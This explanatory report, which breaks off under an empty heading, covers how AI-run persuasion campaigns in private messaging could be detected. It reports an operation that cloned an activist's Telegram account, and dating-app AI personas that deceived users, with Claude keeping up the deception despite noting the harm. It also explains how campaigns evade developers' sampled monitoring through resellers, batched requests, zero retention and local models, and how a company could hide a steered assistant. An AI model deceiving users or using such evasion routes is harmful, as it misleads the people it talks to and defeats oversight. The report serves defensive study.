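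Even an accurate count of contacts doesn't measure how many people were exposed to persuasion. A clinic that sends appointment reminders writes to many people who haven't saved its number, often with software and from one network, and most of them don't answer. Metadata can suggest that such accounts are automated or coordinated, but someone has to read the messages to know whether they argue for anything. Long conversations are ambiguous too, since two people who exchange 40 messages might be discussing a ballot measure, flirting or trading insults.

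Persuasion itself is even harder to infer from metadata. A recipient may argue with an agent for an hour without changing her mind, or find the opening message convincing and never reply. Blocking the agent shows that a recipient didn't want to hear more, but she may already have been persuaded. The provider also doesn't know what any of these recipients thought beforehand.

There is an exception when the campaign wants people to do something on the app itself, such as join a group. WhatsApp keeps counts of actions like this, so it could check whether people the campaign contacted joined more often than similar people who were not contacted. The comparison would mislead if the campaign had picked people who were already likely to join. Messaging providers have no such record of votes or bank payments.

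Metadata may not identify who is responsible for the messages, because a phone number can lead to a reseller and an IP address to a rented server. Police investigating fraud can also seize devices, and a scammer's phone may contain the readable text of every conversation. During a week-long operation against West African scam networks in October 2026, authorities arrested 28 people and seized 356 electronic devices in Ghana and Nigeria, according to IANS's *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts* (2026). Police usually have no grounds to seize the phones of a political campaign that has broken no law.

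A provider can also lose track of a conversation that moves to another app. In 2025 WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted scams linked to a criminal group in Cambodia. The scams began on WhatsApp and continued on Telegram. Such a conversation would look short and unsuccessful in WhatsApp's records. If the victim wrote first on Telegram, the scammer would look there like someone the victim already knew. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write their first WhatsApp messages, so OpenAI had generated text that WhatsApp couldn't read.

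## What AI developers can see in their own records

If the example campaign uses a model hosted on the developer's servers, the app's encryption doesn't hide the campaign's messages from the developer. Each request to the model usually contains the conversation so far, along with the campaign's standing instructions and any information it has recorded about the recipient, neither of which the recipient sees.

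The developer also receives the recipient's replies, because the campaign's software sends them to the model when it requests the next message. A reply shows that the previous message arrived. In the example, the developer could confirm delivery to the 1,000 people in sustained conversations and to anyone else who answered. It couldn't tell whether the campaign had sent the other opening messages or whether they had arrived.

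Developers use their records to investigate individual accounts and to compile statistics from large samples of conversations. So far, only the account investigations have exposed private campaigns.

### Operations that used private conversations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most produced public posts or articles, but one also held private political conversations with people in Iran.

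Anthropic links that operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had an AI agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then talked politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The operators analysed 51,944 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

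Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations but could not confirm how much genuine engagement it drew. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the material had spread through the group's own media and supporting accounts on several platforms. That rating doesn't cover the private conversations, and nobody has published an estimate of whether those conversations changed anyone's mind.

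A commercial scam reached many more people. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users bought in-app coins to keep chatting. The amount they spent would directly measure the scam's effect, but Anthropic does not report the total.

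Reading the conversations one at a time would not have exposed the scam, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it had noted the harm in its written reasoning. Better evidence was in the operator's other records, such as documentation for a feature that disguised the apps while app stores reviewed them. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the studio.

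The example campaign could go undetected in the same way, because an instruction to play a nurse who worries about rents looks harmless until someone notices that the same customer is running 500 such characters.

Anthropic also describes an operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered some targets money, so the aim was to get them to act rather than to change their opinions. Anthropic reports no confirmed recruits.

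OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. They mainly wrote public posts, but one group also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. In these roles, it wrote messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to speak about American policy failures. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible engagement.

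### How an account comes to light

Anthropic says it found seven of the nine influence operations through its own detection systems and investigations. It found the other two through tips, one from a project that tracks Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a Kenyan operator returning to its platform.

The records can be especially good evidence of who is responsible, which metadata often can't establish. Staff at Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but repeatedly named their employers and job titles in their prompts. According to OpenAI, the people behind one of the Chinese operations uploaded work reports to ChatGPT that described their objectives and their methods for avoiding detection. A more careful operator would leave such details out of prompts and uploads.

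Anthropic can sometimes find where content written with Claude was published. It matched one text written for Russian state media to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Investigators can't do this for a private message, because there is no published copy to find.

The number of cases in these reports is a poor measure of how many campaigns exist. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, and each developer looks for violations of its own rules, which differ between companies. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI prohibits mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate, while xAI has no clear election policies. The same campaign could break one company's rules and be allowed by another. Bernard also notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentions none that used the company's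 own generative AI. Google may have found none or left them out.

### Campaigns that leave partial records or none

A campaign can hide behind a reseller, which buys access to a model and sells it on. The dating studio used resellers in China that gave it a changing supply of accounts, which can make one campaign look like many customers. In another of Anthropic's cases, one account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, which a developer could mistake for a single customer.

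Some business services offer "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store prompts or replies. One platform for biology researchers used such a service to conceal what its users were asking Claude. A persuasion campaign could do the same, leaving the developer with no conversations to search after a tip.

Records can also end up at a company the user never chose. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model. If someone ran a campaign on Kimi during that time, Anthropic might have records of it.

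Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer has no record of that use. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models.

An operator might build a system with a hosted model and run it on local ones. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the system kept running. If a persuasion campaign worked this way, the AI developer would have a record of how someone built the software but not of its conversations with the people it targeted.

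### How Anthropic Insights works

Investigations find particular accounts, while Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, looks for patterns across many users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The system draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on.
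3. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It sorts answers to open-ended questions into groups with similar meanings, and Claude writes a description of each group.
4. The system removes or merges groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.

Researchers receive the descriptions and counts but never the conversations.

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design their own studies with this tool. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the partners were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each partner received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic could review their work for privacy problems, confidential information, inaccuracies and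 anything that would help people break its rules, but it could not stop them from publishing unflattering findings.

The partners first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude's users, who have fewer casual and creative conversations. These errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind the results.

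Before releasing the data, Anthropic's staff checked every group description and altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups in each study. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will also make small campaigns harder to see.

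None of the three studies measured persuasion. Oxford's early results come closest. People tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and they pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. Claude's tone may have affected the users, or their mood may have affected Claude's replies. The results concern feelings during a conversation and don't include what people believed before or after it.

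The Stanford group found that people handed consequential work to Claude in more than half of conversations, especially when they wanted legal or financial guidance. A company that steered its assistant would therefore have many chances to influence important decisions. The study doesn't show how often people would go along with the steering.

### How many conversations are political

Published statistics also give some idea of how often a chatbot has a chance to influence a vote. The September figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the Election Day figures come from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The spring figure comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an outside analysis of data Anthropic had made public.

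| Type of conversation | Period in 2026 | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics | April–May | About 0.5% |
| Touches on politics, policy or social issues | A week in September | 5.75% |
| About elections or voting | A week in September | 0.51% |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | A week in September | 0.01% |
| Breaks Anthropic's election rules | A week in September | 0.002% |
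| Touches on politics | Election Day | About 10% |
| About elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |

The spring figure is less than a tenth of the broad September one, probably in large part because it includes only conversations mainly about politics. A shop owner's question about how a new tariff will affect her business, for example, touches on politics but is mainly about her business.

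Anthropic found that the share of conversations about elections was about ten times as high on Election Day as in September. Velez and colleagues' stealth experiment ended five weeks before the vote, so it missed the period when a steered assistant would have had the most chances to influence voters. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a biased answer might have more influence there than in a Senate race.

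The figure for broken rules is based on very few cases. If all 250,000 conversations in the September sample were American, 0.002 percent is about five conversations, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.005 percent. The figure also leaves out violations that could not be recognized from the conversation, such as those by the dating personas.

Outsiders can learn more from such statistics when they have a comparison group. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent. The comparison was possible because the dates and places of the primaries were public. Researchers looking for a hidden campaign would not know which states or weeks to compare.

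### Why a small campaign disappears from the sample

Suppose the example campaign runs on a hosted model that has 100 million conversations during the same period. A random sample of 250,000 would be expected to include 2.5 of the campaign's 1,000 sustained conversations:

250,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 2.5

There is an 8 percent chance that the sample would contain none of the campaign's conversations. Anthropic doesn't give its minimum group size, but if it were ten conversations, the campaign would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of reaching it. Researchers would need a sample of about 1.6 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of including at least ten from the campaign.

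The opening messages might be easier to find. If the campaign's software made a separate request for each of the 50,000, the sample would include about 125 of them, perhaps enough to form a group. But the software could request 50 openings at a time, as the Kenyan operator did with tweets. With only 1,000 requests, the expected number in the sample would again be 2.5.

A larger sample might not help, because each group must include a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. All 500 of the campaign's messaging accounts could get their text through a single account with the AI developer. The system would then drop the group of campaign conversations, however large, or merge it with other conversations. The rule keeps Anthropic from exposing an individual customer, so it would also hide the campaign.

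The pilot would have missed the campaign anyway, because it covered only Anthropic's free and paid consumer plans. It left out business customers and the API, which an operator's software would normally use to reach the model. Anthropic could include this traffic in future studies. It already publishes monthly figures on API use in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

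Even if a few campaign conversations appeared in the results, errors would outnumber them. When Anthropic checked an earlier version of the tool by hand, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. In a sample of 250,000, that would be 7,500 conversations, or 3,000 for each campaign conversation. The check covered descriptions of a conversation's topic. Judgements about the model's behaviour, which a study of persuasion would need, may be less accurate.

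The wording of the questions also affects the results. If researchers ask how the assistant tried to influence the user, Claude will name some attempt in every conversation, even one about a soup recipe. Anthropic warns that such questions exaggerate how often things go wrong and recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". A better question would be whether the assistant argued for a political position that the user had not raised, with "no" as an option. Group descriptions can still overstate a problem, because the instructions for writing them slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour.

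If the developer still has the records, it can search all of them for a phrase from a reported message instead of relying on a sample.

### When the developer may be the persuader

A steered assistant would be much easier to find with Insights than a campaign that texts strangers. If a company's assistant raised a topic as often as Velez and colleagues' assistant raised basic income, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 8,500 that included the topic, from thousands of accounts, which would easily pass the minimum group size. But the company under suspicion would be running the analysis.

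In the pilot, Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis and checked the results before its partners saw them. The partners were free to publish what they received but could not verify that it was complete, so a dishonest company could leave out the users it had steered. A company could also miss a problem unintentionally, because Claude judges its own conversations. If training had given Claude a political lean, it might label arguments with the same lean as neutral.

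Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a study of 1 million Claude conversations, about 6 percent of which asked for personal guidance. The study measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, with rates of 25 percent for those about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. Anthropic used the results in training newer models. Publishing these results is good evidence that Anthropic will report a fault it wants to fix, but weaker evidence that a company would report steering it had chosen to do.

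Threat reports also involve a conflict of interest. The operations in OpenAI's June report used fake accounts to attack the company's own industry, blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate and found no sign that the operation had shifted opinion, but it had more reason to publicize this case than one in which fake accounts praised it.

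Outsiders have few ways to check any of these companies. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel objects that no independent source can corroborate the usage data AI companies release. Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Google's ATLAS report covers how people use Gemini, but Free Systems found it too coarse to separate out political uses. According to Bernard, Meta's 2026 elections statement contains no information about safeguards for its Meta AI assistant or Llama models.

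An outside auditor could test the tool by adding invented conversations to the sample, some of them steered, and counting how many of the steered ones it caught. This would measure the tool's accuracy but not whether the company reports honestly on real users. To check that, researchers could compare the company's statistics with chat histories that users donated. If an assistant brought up the topic of basic income in 3 percent of the donated conversations and almost never in the company's figures, either the donors were unusual or the company had left something out.

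## What each method costs in privacy

The example campaign has only 500 accounts, but every method of finding them also collects data about uninvolved people. The table uses the numbers from earlier sections.

| Method | Data examined in the example | Who agreed | Who holds it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipline | About 545 reported messages | The person who reports | Fact-checkers | Who reported whom, and the message |
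| Data donation, 1,000 people | 140,000 one-to-one chats, or about 2,000 with strangers | The donor | Researchers | Both sides of private chats |
| Sentinel panel, 2,000 people | Everything strangers send, for as long as members stay | The panellist | Researchers | A growing record of each member's contacts |
| Planted accounts | Chats with whoever writes to them | Nobody | Researchers | What a sincere stranger told a fictional person |
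| Platform metadata | Records of 5 million users | Users, by accepting the terms | The platform | Who talks to whom |
| AI developer's records | 250,000 sampled conversations, or one customer's full history | The customer, but not the people its software writes to | The developer | Whole conversations and the campaign's notes on each recipient |

A tipline intrudes least because users choose each message they send. The AI developer's records may reveal the most about a single person, since they can include a profile she has never seen, held by a company she doesn't know is involved.

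### When only one person consents

Chats always involve someone besides the donor. Chauchard and Garimella (2023), in *Collecting WhatsApp Data for Social Science Research*, call the donor a "gateway user" and point out that gateway users cannot speak for the other people in a chat. Those people did not write their messages for researchers. Asking them all for permission may be impossible, and in a study of a covert campaign, asking would warn its operator.

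Their tool, WhatsApp Explorer, therefore removes names and leaves out one-to-one chats. However, *Protocol / Data Donation Program*, a plan for a WhatsApp study in India and Brazil, acknowledges that replacing names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes can never make everyone anonymous, because people identify themselves in ways that software can't predict. The lead researcher and two colleagues therefore review all the text and images before the analysis, but this safeguard exposes the messages to three people. One-to-one chats are even harder to anonymize, because anyone who recognizes the donor can often guess who the other person is.

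An unknown automated sender has a weaker claim to privacy. A program has no private life, and an organization that writes to 50,000 strangers can't reasonably expect all of them to keep its messages secret. A text from a campaign's bot is similar to a leaflet put through someone's door, which the recipient can show to anyone.

This reply is convincing once somebody has established that the sender is a campaign. Before that, the sender could be a volunteer, someone answering a dating profile or a source writing to a journalist. In the donation example, a filter would go through all 140,000 chats, and researchers would then have to examine about 1,990 chats with other strangers to find the campaign's ten.

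If the filter runs on the donor's phone and deletes what it rejects, no researcher sees the other 138,000 chats. But the donor still has a program on her phone that can read everything, and a software error or a court order could change what it sends.

Researchers could also collect the data in stages. Each donor's phone would first send only coded versions of the account numbers of strangers who had messaged the donor, and researchers would ask for the message text only if the same account had written to at least two donors. With 5,000 donors, this would probably find a campaign account, along with some couriers and clinics. The coding would need a secret key, because a computer could otherwise encode every possible phone number and look up the matches.

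### Why metadata is sensitive

Records of who messages whom, and when, can reveal private facts without the text of the messages. If a woman messages a cancer clinic, then a lawyer who writes wills, then her three brothers late at night, anyone who sees those records can guess that she is seriously ill. EU law protects the confidentiality of this "traffic data" as well as the content of messages.

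A participant who withholds a chat may still share its metadata. *Protocol / Data Donation Program* describes a plan to collect each participant's address book and a list of the people they had chatted with, in coded form, in addition to the groups they chose to share. A participant could withhold every message to her psychiatrist and still contribute a record that the two had been in touch. Codes hide the names but leave the pattern of contacts, which someone who knows her might recognize.

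*Policy Directions on Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) recommends metadata analysis and better user reporting as alternatives to moderation that would undermine encryption. These would protect the text of messages, but platform-wide metadata analysis covers every user. The detector in the platform example wrongly flagged about 5,000 people, and an analyst checking those flags would look at who each person messages.

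The results of an investigation are sensitive too. If the campaign chose undecided voters, a list of the 50,000 people it contacted would reveal something about their politics. The 1,000 who kept talking have shown they will discuss an election with a stranger, so their names would be useful to the next campaign or to a scammer.

### Scanning on the phone

Client-side scanning checks messages on the phone itself, where end-to-end encryption doesn't hide them:

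1. The app stores a list of fingerprints, or hashes, of known illegal images.
2. Before it encrypts a picture, it computes the picture's fingerprint and compares it with the list.
3. If there is a match, it alerts the provider or an authority.
4. If there is no match, it encrypts and sends the picture as usual.

Its supporters mainly want to find images of child sexual abuse. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from anoni.net, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, argues that matching known images is effective, already in use and protects privacy. The software doesn't have to interpret a picture, and investigators can't reconstruct the picture from its fingerprint. A match can also lead police to a child who needs help.

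The same summary cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security researchers concluded that client-side scanning is in effect bulk interception, spread across every device. The encryption still works, but a third party can inspect messages before they are encrypted. Users can't tell which pictures the fingerprints on the scanner's list represent, so whoever controls the list could add a protest leaflet without their knowledge. The scanner also gives hackers something new to attack.

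On December 1, Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plans.

Fingerprint matching is unlikely to work for persuasion, even if one accepts the case for using it on images. A fingerprint list needs items that somebody has already found and confirmed. The example campaign sends 50,000 different openings, so finding one would not help a phone recognize the next. The app would need a classifier that interprets what people write, which is much more intrusive than comparing fingerprints.

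It would also be wrong about most of the messages it flagged. If the 5 million users each sent 20 messages a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. The campaign's opening messages, spread over four weeks, come to about 1,800 a day. Even if the classifier caught them all, fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct, and many of the rest would be messages between friends arguing about politics. Unlike an image of child abuse, which is illegal whoever sends it, a paragraph about rent control is part of a campaign only because of who sent it and why.

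Matching works for accounts. Once investigators have identified some of the campaign's 500 accounts, a phone can check whether any of them has messaged the phone's owner. If owners agree, this check could measure the campaign's reach without anyone reading a message. Investigators would still need a way to collect the results.

### Adding noise to the answers

Researchers often protect people by publishing only totals and withholding any total below an aggregation threshold, such as ten people. This can fail when someone compares two publications. If researchers report that a campaign contacted 20 panel members, then report 19 after one member leaves, anyone who knows who left can infer that the campaign had contacted that person.

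Differential privacy protects people by mathematically limiting how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72.

Each phone can meet the limit by randomizing its own answer about whether the campaign has written to its owner. It sends the true answer with probability *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε), which is 73.1 percent at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. At that setting, a phone whose owner the campaign contacted is 2.72 times as likely to send a "yes" as a phone whose owner it didn't. If a single "yes" leaks, the probability that the campaign contacted that phone's owner rises only from 1 percent to 2.7 percent.

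Researchers can correct the total because they know how often the phones lie. If λ is the share of "yes" answers and *n* the number of people:

- Estimated contact rate = (λ − 0.269) ÷ 0.462
- Standard error = √(λ(1 − λ) ÷ *n*) ÷ 0.462

With a true contact rate of 1 percent, λ is about 27.4 percent. For 5 million users, the standard error is 0.04 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. For a panel of 2,000, the standard error is 2.2 points, more than twice the true rate. The panel would produce about 547 "yes" answers with the campaign and 538 without it, but the total varies by about 20 by chance. Researchers would need roughly 37,000 people to reduce the standard error to half a point.

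Much less noise is needed if a trusted holder collects the true answers and adds noise once, to the total. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 1.4 people at ε = 1, however large the group.

| Standard error, in percentage points | 5 million users | Panel of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added on each phone | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Noise added once by a trusted holder | Under 0.0001 | 0.07 |
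| Ordinary sampling error, for comparison | None, if everyone answers | 0.22 |

For the panel, the noise is added only once and is smaller than the sampling error from having only 2,000 members. But whoever holds the data has every member's true answer, and a thief or a court could obtain those answers.

Repeated publication weakens the protection, because each new result reveals a little more. The epsilons of separate results add up, so 52 weekly totals at ε = 1 could give a panellist a combined ε of 52. Keeping the year's total at 1 would require adding noise of about 74 people to each weekly count, far more than the five or so panellists the campaign contacts each week. Researchers can avoid this by counting each panellist only in the week a campaign account first wrote to her. She then appears in at most one total, so the year's series can have an ε of 1 with noise of about 1.4 people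 in each weekly count.

### Adding up answers without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets researchers compute a total without seeing anyone's answer. Suppose that Ana's true answer is 1, for "yes", and Ben's and Chen's are both 0. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone in the pair adds it and the other subtracts it:

- Ana and Ben share 37, Ana and Chen share 12, and Ben and Chen share 58.
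- Ana's phone sends 1 + 37 + 12 = 50.
- Ben's phone sends 0 − 37 + 58 = 21.
- Chen's phone sends 0 − 12 − 58 = −70.

The server adds 50, 21 and −70 and gets 1, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel. Real systems use much larger numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each submission looks random. They also need backup keys, since the numbers don't cancel if Chen's phone loses its connection halfway through.

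The total can still reveal something about a person, as with the panellist who left. To limit this, each phone can add a small share of noise to its answer before sending it. These shares can add up to about as much noise as a trusted holder would add, so the panel could get close to the 0.07-point standard error without anyone holding the true answers.

This method can count contacts with a known campaign but can't discover a new one, because researchers must specify what the phones look for. It also makes cheating harder to detect. A hostile participant could submit 1,000 instead of 1, and the server couldn't see which phone did it. Some systems require a mathematical proof that each hidden answer is a 0 or a 1, but a participant can still submit a false 0 or 1.

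### Data protection and consent

The GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive data. Researchers can use them with explicit consent, but EU or national law can also permit scientific research without it if there are safeguards. Researchers need not notify each person if doing so would seriously impair the study. A European university may therefore be able to study a stranger's messages lawfully without consent. The details differ between countries, and an ethics board can still refuse.

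In the United States, federal research rules let ethics boards waive consent for some low-risk studies. Wiretap law may also apply to a panel that captures messages continuously. Federal law generally allows interception if one party consents, but California and some other states require everyone's consent. It is debatable whether an app that reads a message after delivery "intercepts" it, so a national panel would need legal advice for each state.

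### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to some data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes. Researchers who meet basic conditions can get public data directly. To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to elections, and apply to a national regulator. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't, and can extend the deadline. It can also require researchers to work inside a secure system that the data never leave.

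The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) reports that WhatsApp came under these rules in January 2026, but only because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature. Private messaging is excluded from the obligations, according to MLex's *WhatsApp designated as very large online platform under EU digital service law* (2026). The DSA therefore gives researchers no way to obtain WhatsApp's records of private chats, or even its metadata about them. The app in the example has only 5 million users, too few for these rules to apply even if they covered private messaging.

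The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, and ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Researchers could then apply for non-public data on how it answers questions about elections, which might help them detect a steered assistant. It is less clear whether a regulator would grant access to users' conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to answer many of the questions the designation raises.

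### Message scanning in the EU and Britain

EU law generally prohibits providers from examining private communications. In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary exception for companies that voluntarily look for child sexual abuse, after an earlier one had lapsed on April 3. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) limits the exception to that purpose and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation. A persuasion detector that read encrypted chats to find political arguments would violate all three conditions.

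The exception also covers metadata, but only for the same purpose. A provider that wanted to search metadata for signs of political campaigns in Europe would need another legal basis. It might have one for stopping spam or fraud, but a polite conversation about a referendum is not spam or fraud.

The temporary law expires on April 3, 2028, and negotiations on a permanent one are close to a deadline. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific users and require a judge's permission, while the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, disagree. In late November the negotiators had provisionally left out encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

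That exclusion is now less certain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on phones. Governments' ambassadors met on December 2, and the next round of talks is due on December 8. The dispute concerns only child sexual abuse, so no version would authorize scanning for political persuasion.

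Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse in private messages. Alphonso and colleagues note that the government admitted in 2023 that the technology to scan WhatsApp and Signal securely did not exist. Ofcom's power to order scanning does not extend to political persuasion. As passed, the Act also bars Ofcom's codes of practice from recommending automated analysis of private messages or their metadata, so a code couldn't recommend the kind of detector described for platforms.

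### Political advertising and disclosure

Other laws put duties on the campaign. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid political messages and organized campaigns in any medium, but not opinions people express in a personal capacity. It requires a label that names the sponsor, restricts the use of personal data to target online ads, and bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. An AI agent that chats with voters on behalf of a party could well fall under these rules.

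In a private channel, only the recipient would see the label. Researchers may learn more from the records that firms selling political advertising services must keep, some of which researchers and journalists can request. To request records about a private campaign, they would have to know which firm to ask.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. They don't have to disclose their purpose, which was the only information that weakened persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The Act also bans AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. To prove a violation, a regulator would need the conversations and probably evidence of their effect.

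American rules on political texts focus more on how a campaign sends them than on their content. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent for texts from an automatic dialling system. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which generally excludes software that texts people from a voter list. The national Do Not Call registry doesn't cover political messages. Some states require campaigns to disclose the use of AI, but no general federal rule requires this in political texts.

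Tailoring can also defeat a legal test based on repetition. Under federal election rules, a political committee's phone calls need a disclaimer if it makes more than 500 "identical or substantially similar" calls within 30 days. Calls that differ only in the recipient's name, occupation or location still count as substantially similar. If a regulator applied the same test to AI texts, a campaign could argue that hardly any of its conversations were substantially similar.

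### How a state could misuse a detector

A tool that finds coordinated persuasion would also find legitimate political organizing. A trade union that trains 500 volunteers to write to strangers before a strike vote would produce much the same metadata as the example campaign, and its volunteers would all argue for the same conclusion. Looking for false identities helps separate the two in a democracy, but it is less useful in a country where opponents of the government have to hide their names to be safe.

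The data would be dangerous even if the detector worked perfectly. A government that demanded an opposition campaign's records would get a list of the 50,000 people the campaign had tried to reach, with the 1,000 most interested marked. It could question or threaten them without breaking any encryption. Alphonso and colleagues cite research from Cameroon, where officials routinely seize and inspect the phones of suspected Anglophone dissenters. Their longer report, *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (2025), describes how in 2015 Turkish authorities charged two Vice News journalists and their translator with aiding a terrorist organization, and cited their encryption software as evidence. A record that someone had reported, donated or received a banned argument could also be used as evidence.

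A state could also decide what counts as a campaign. If phones check for known accounts, officials could add an activist's number to the list. If software looks for a particular argument, they could pick one the opposition uses. People can abuse reporting tools without changing the software, as organized groups already do when they flood platforms with false reports.

Requiring a judge to approve each search would help in countries with independent courts. Publishing the criteria and having outsiders check the list would make political additions easier to spot. Where courts are not independent, it is safer not to build the database. A government that seized a secure aggregation server would find noisy totals and no names, but it could still order the developer to send every phone an update that reports the true answers.

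## Combining sources to estimate a campaign's size and effect

A tipline, a panel and a platform may each find only some of a campaign's accounts. If investigators can compare the lists, the overlap lets them estimate how many accounts nobody found.

### Counting accounts from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many accounts a campaign uses. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and check how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

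Suppose that tips identify 40 of the example campaign's accounts and that a cautious metadata review by the provider identifies 200. Sixteen accounts are on both lists, so the provider found 40 percent of the accounts that recipients reported. If it also found 40 percent of all the campaign's accounts, the total is:

40 × 200 ÷ 16 = 500

An overlap of 16 is small, and chance alone leaves a 95 percent interval of roughly 360 to 760.

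Mistakes in the lists usually raise the estimate. If 20 of the provider's 200 accounts are innocent, the correct calculation is 40 × 180 ÷ 16 = 450, so the false alarms raised the estimate by 50, to 500. If recipients mistype the numbers of four accounts that are on both lists, the overlap falls from 16 to 12 and the estimate rises from 500 to 667.

### When both methods catch the same accounts

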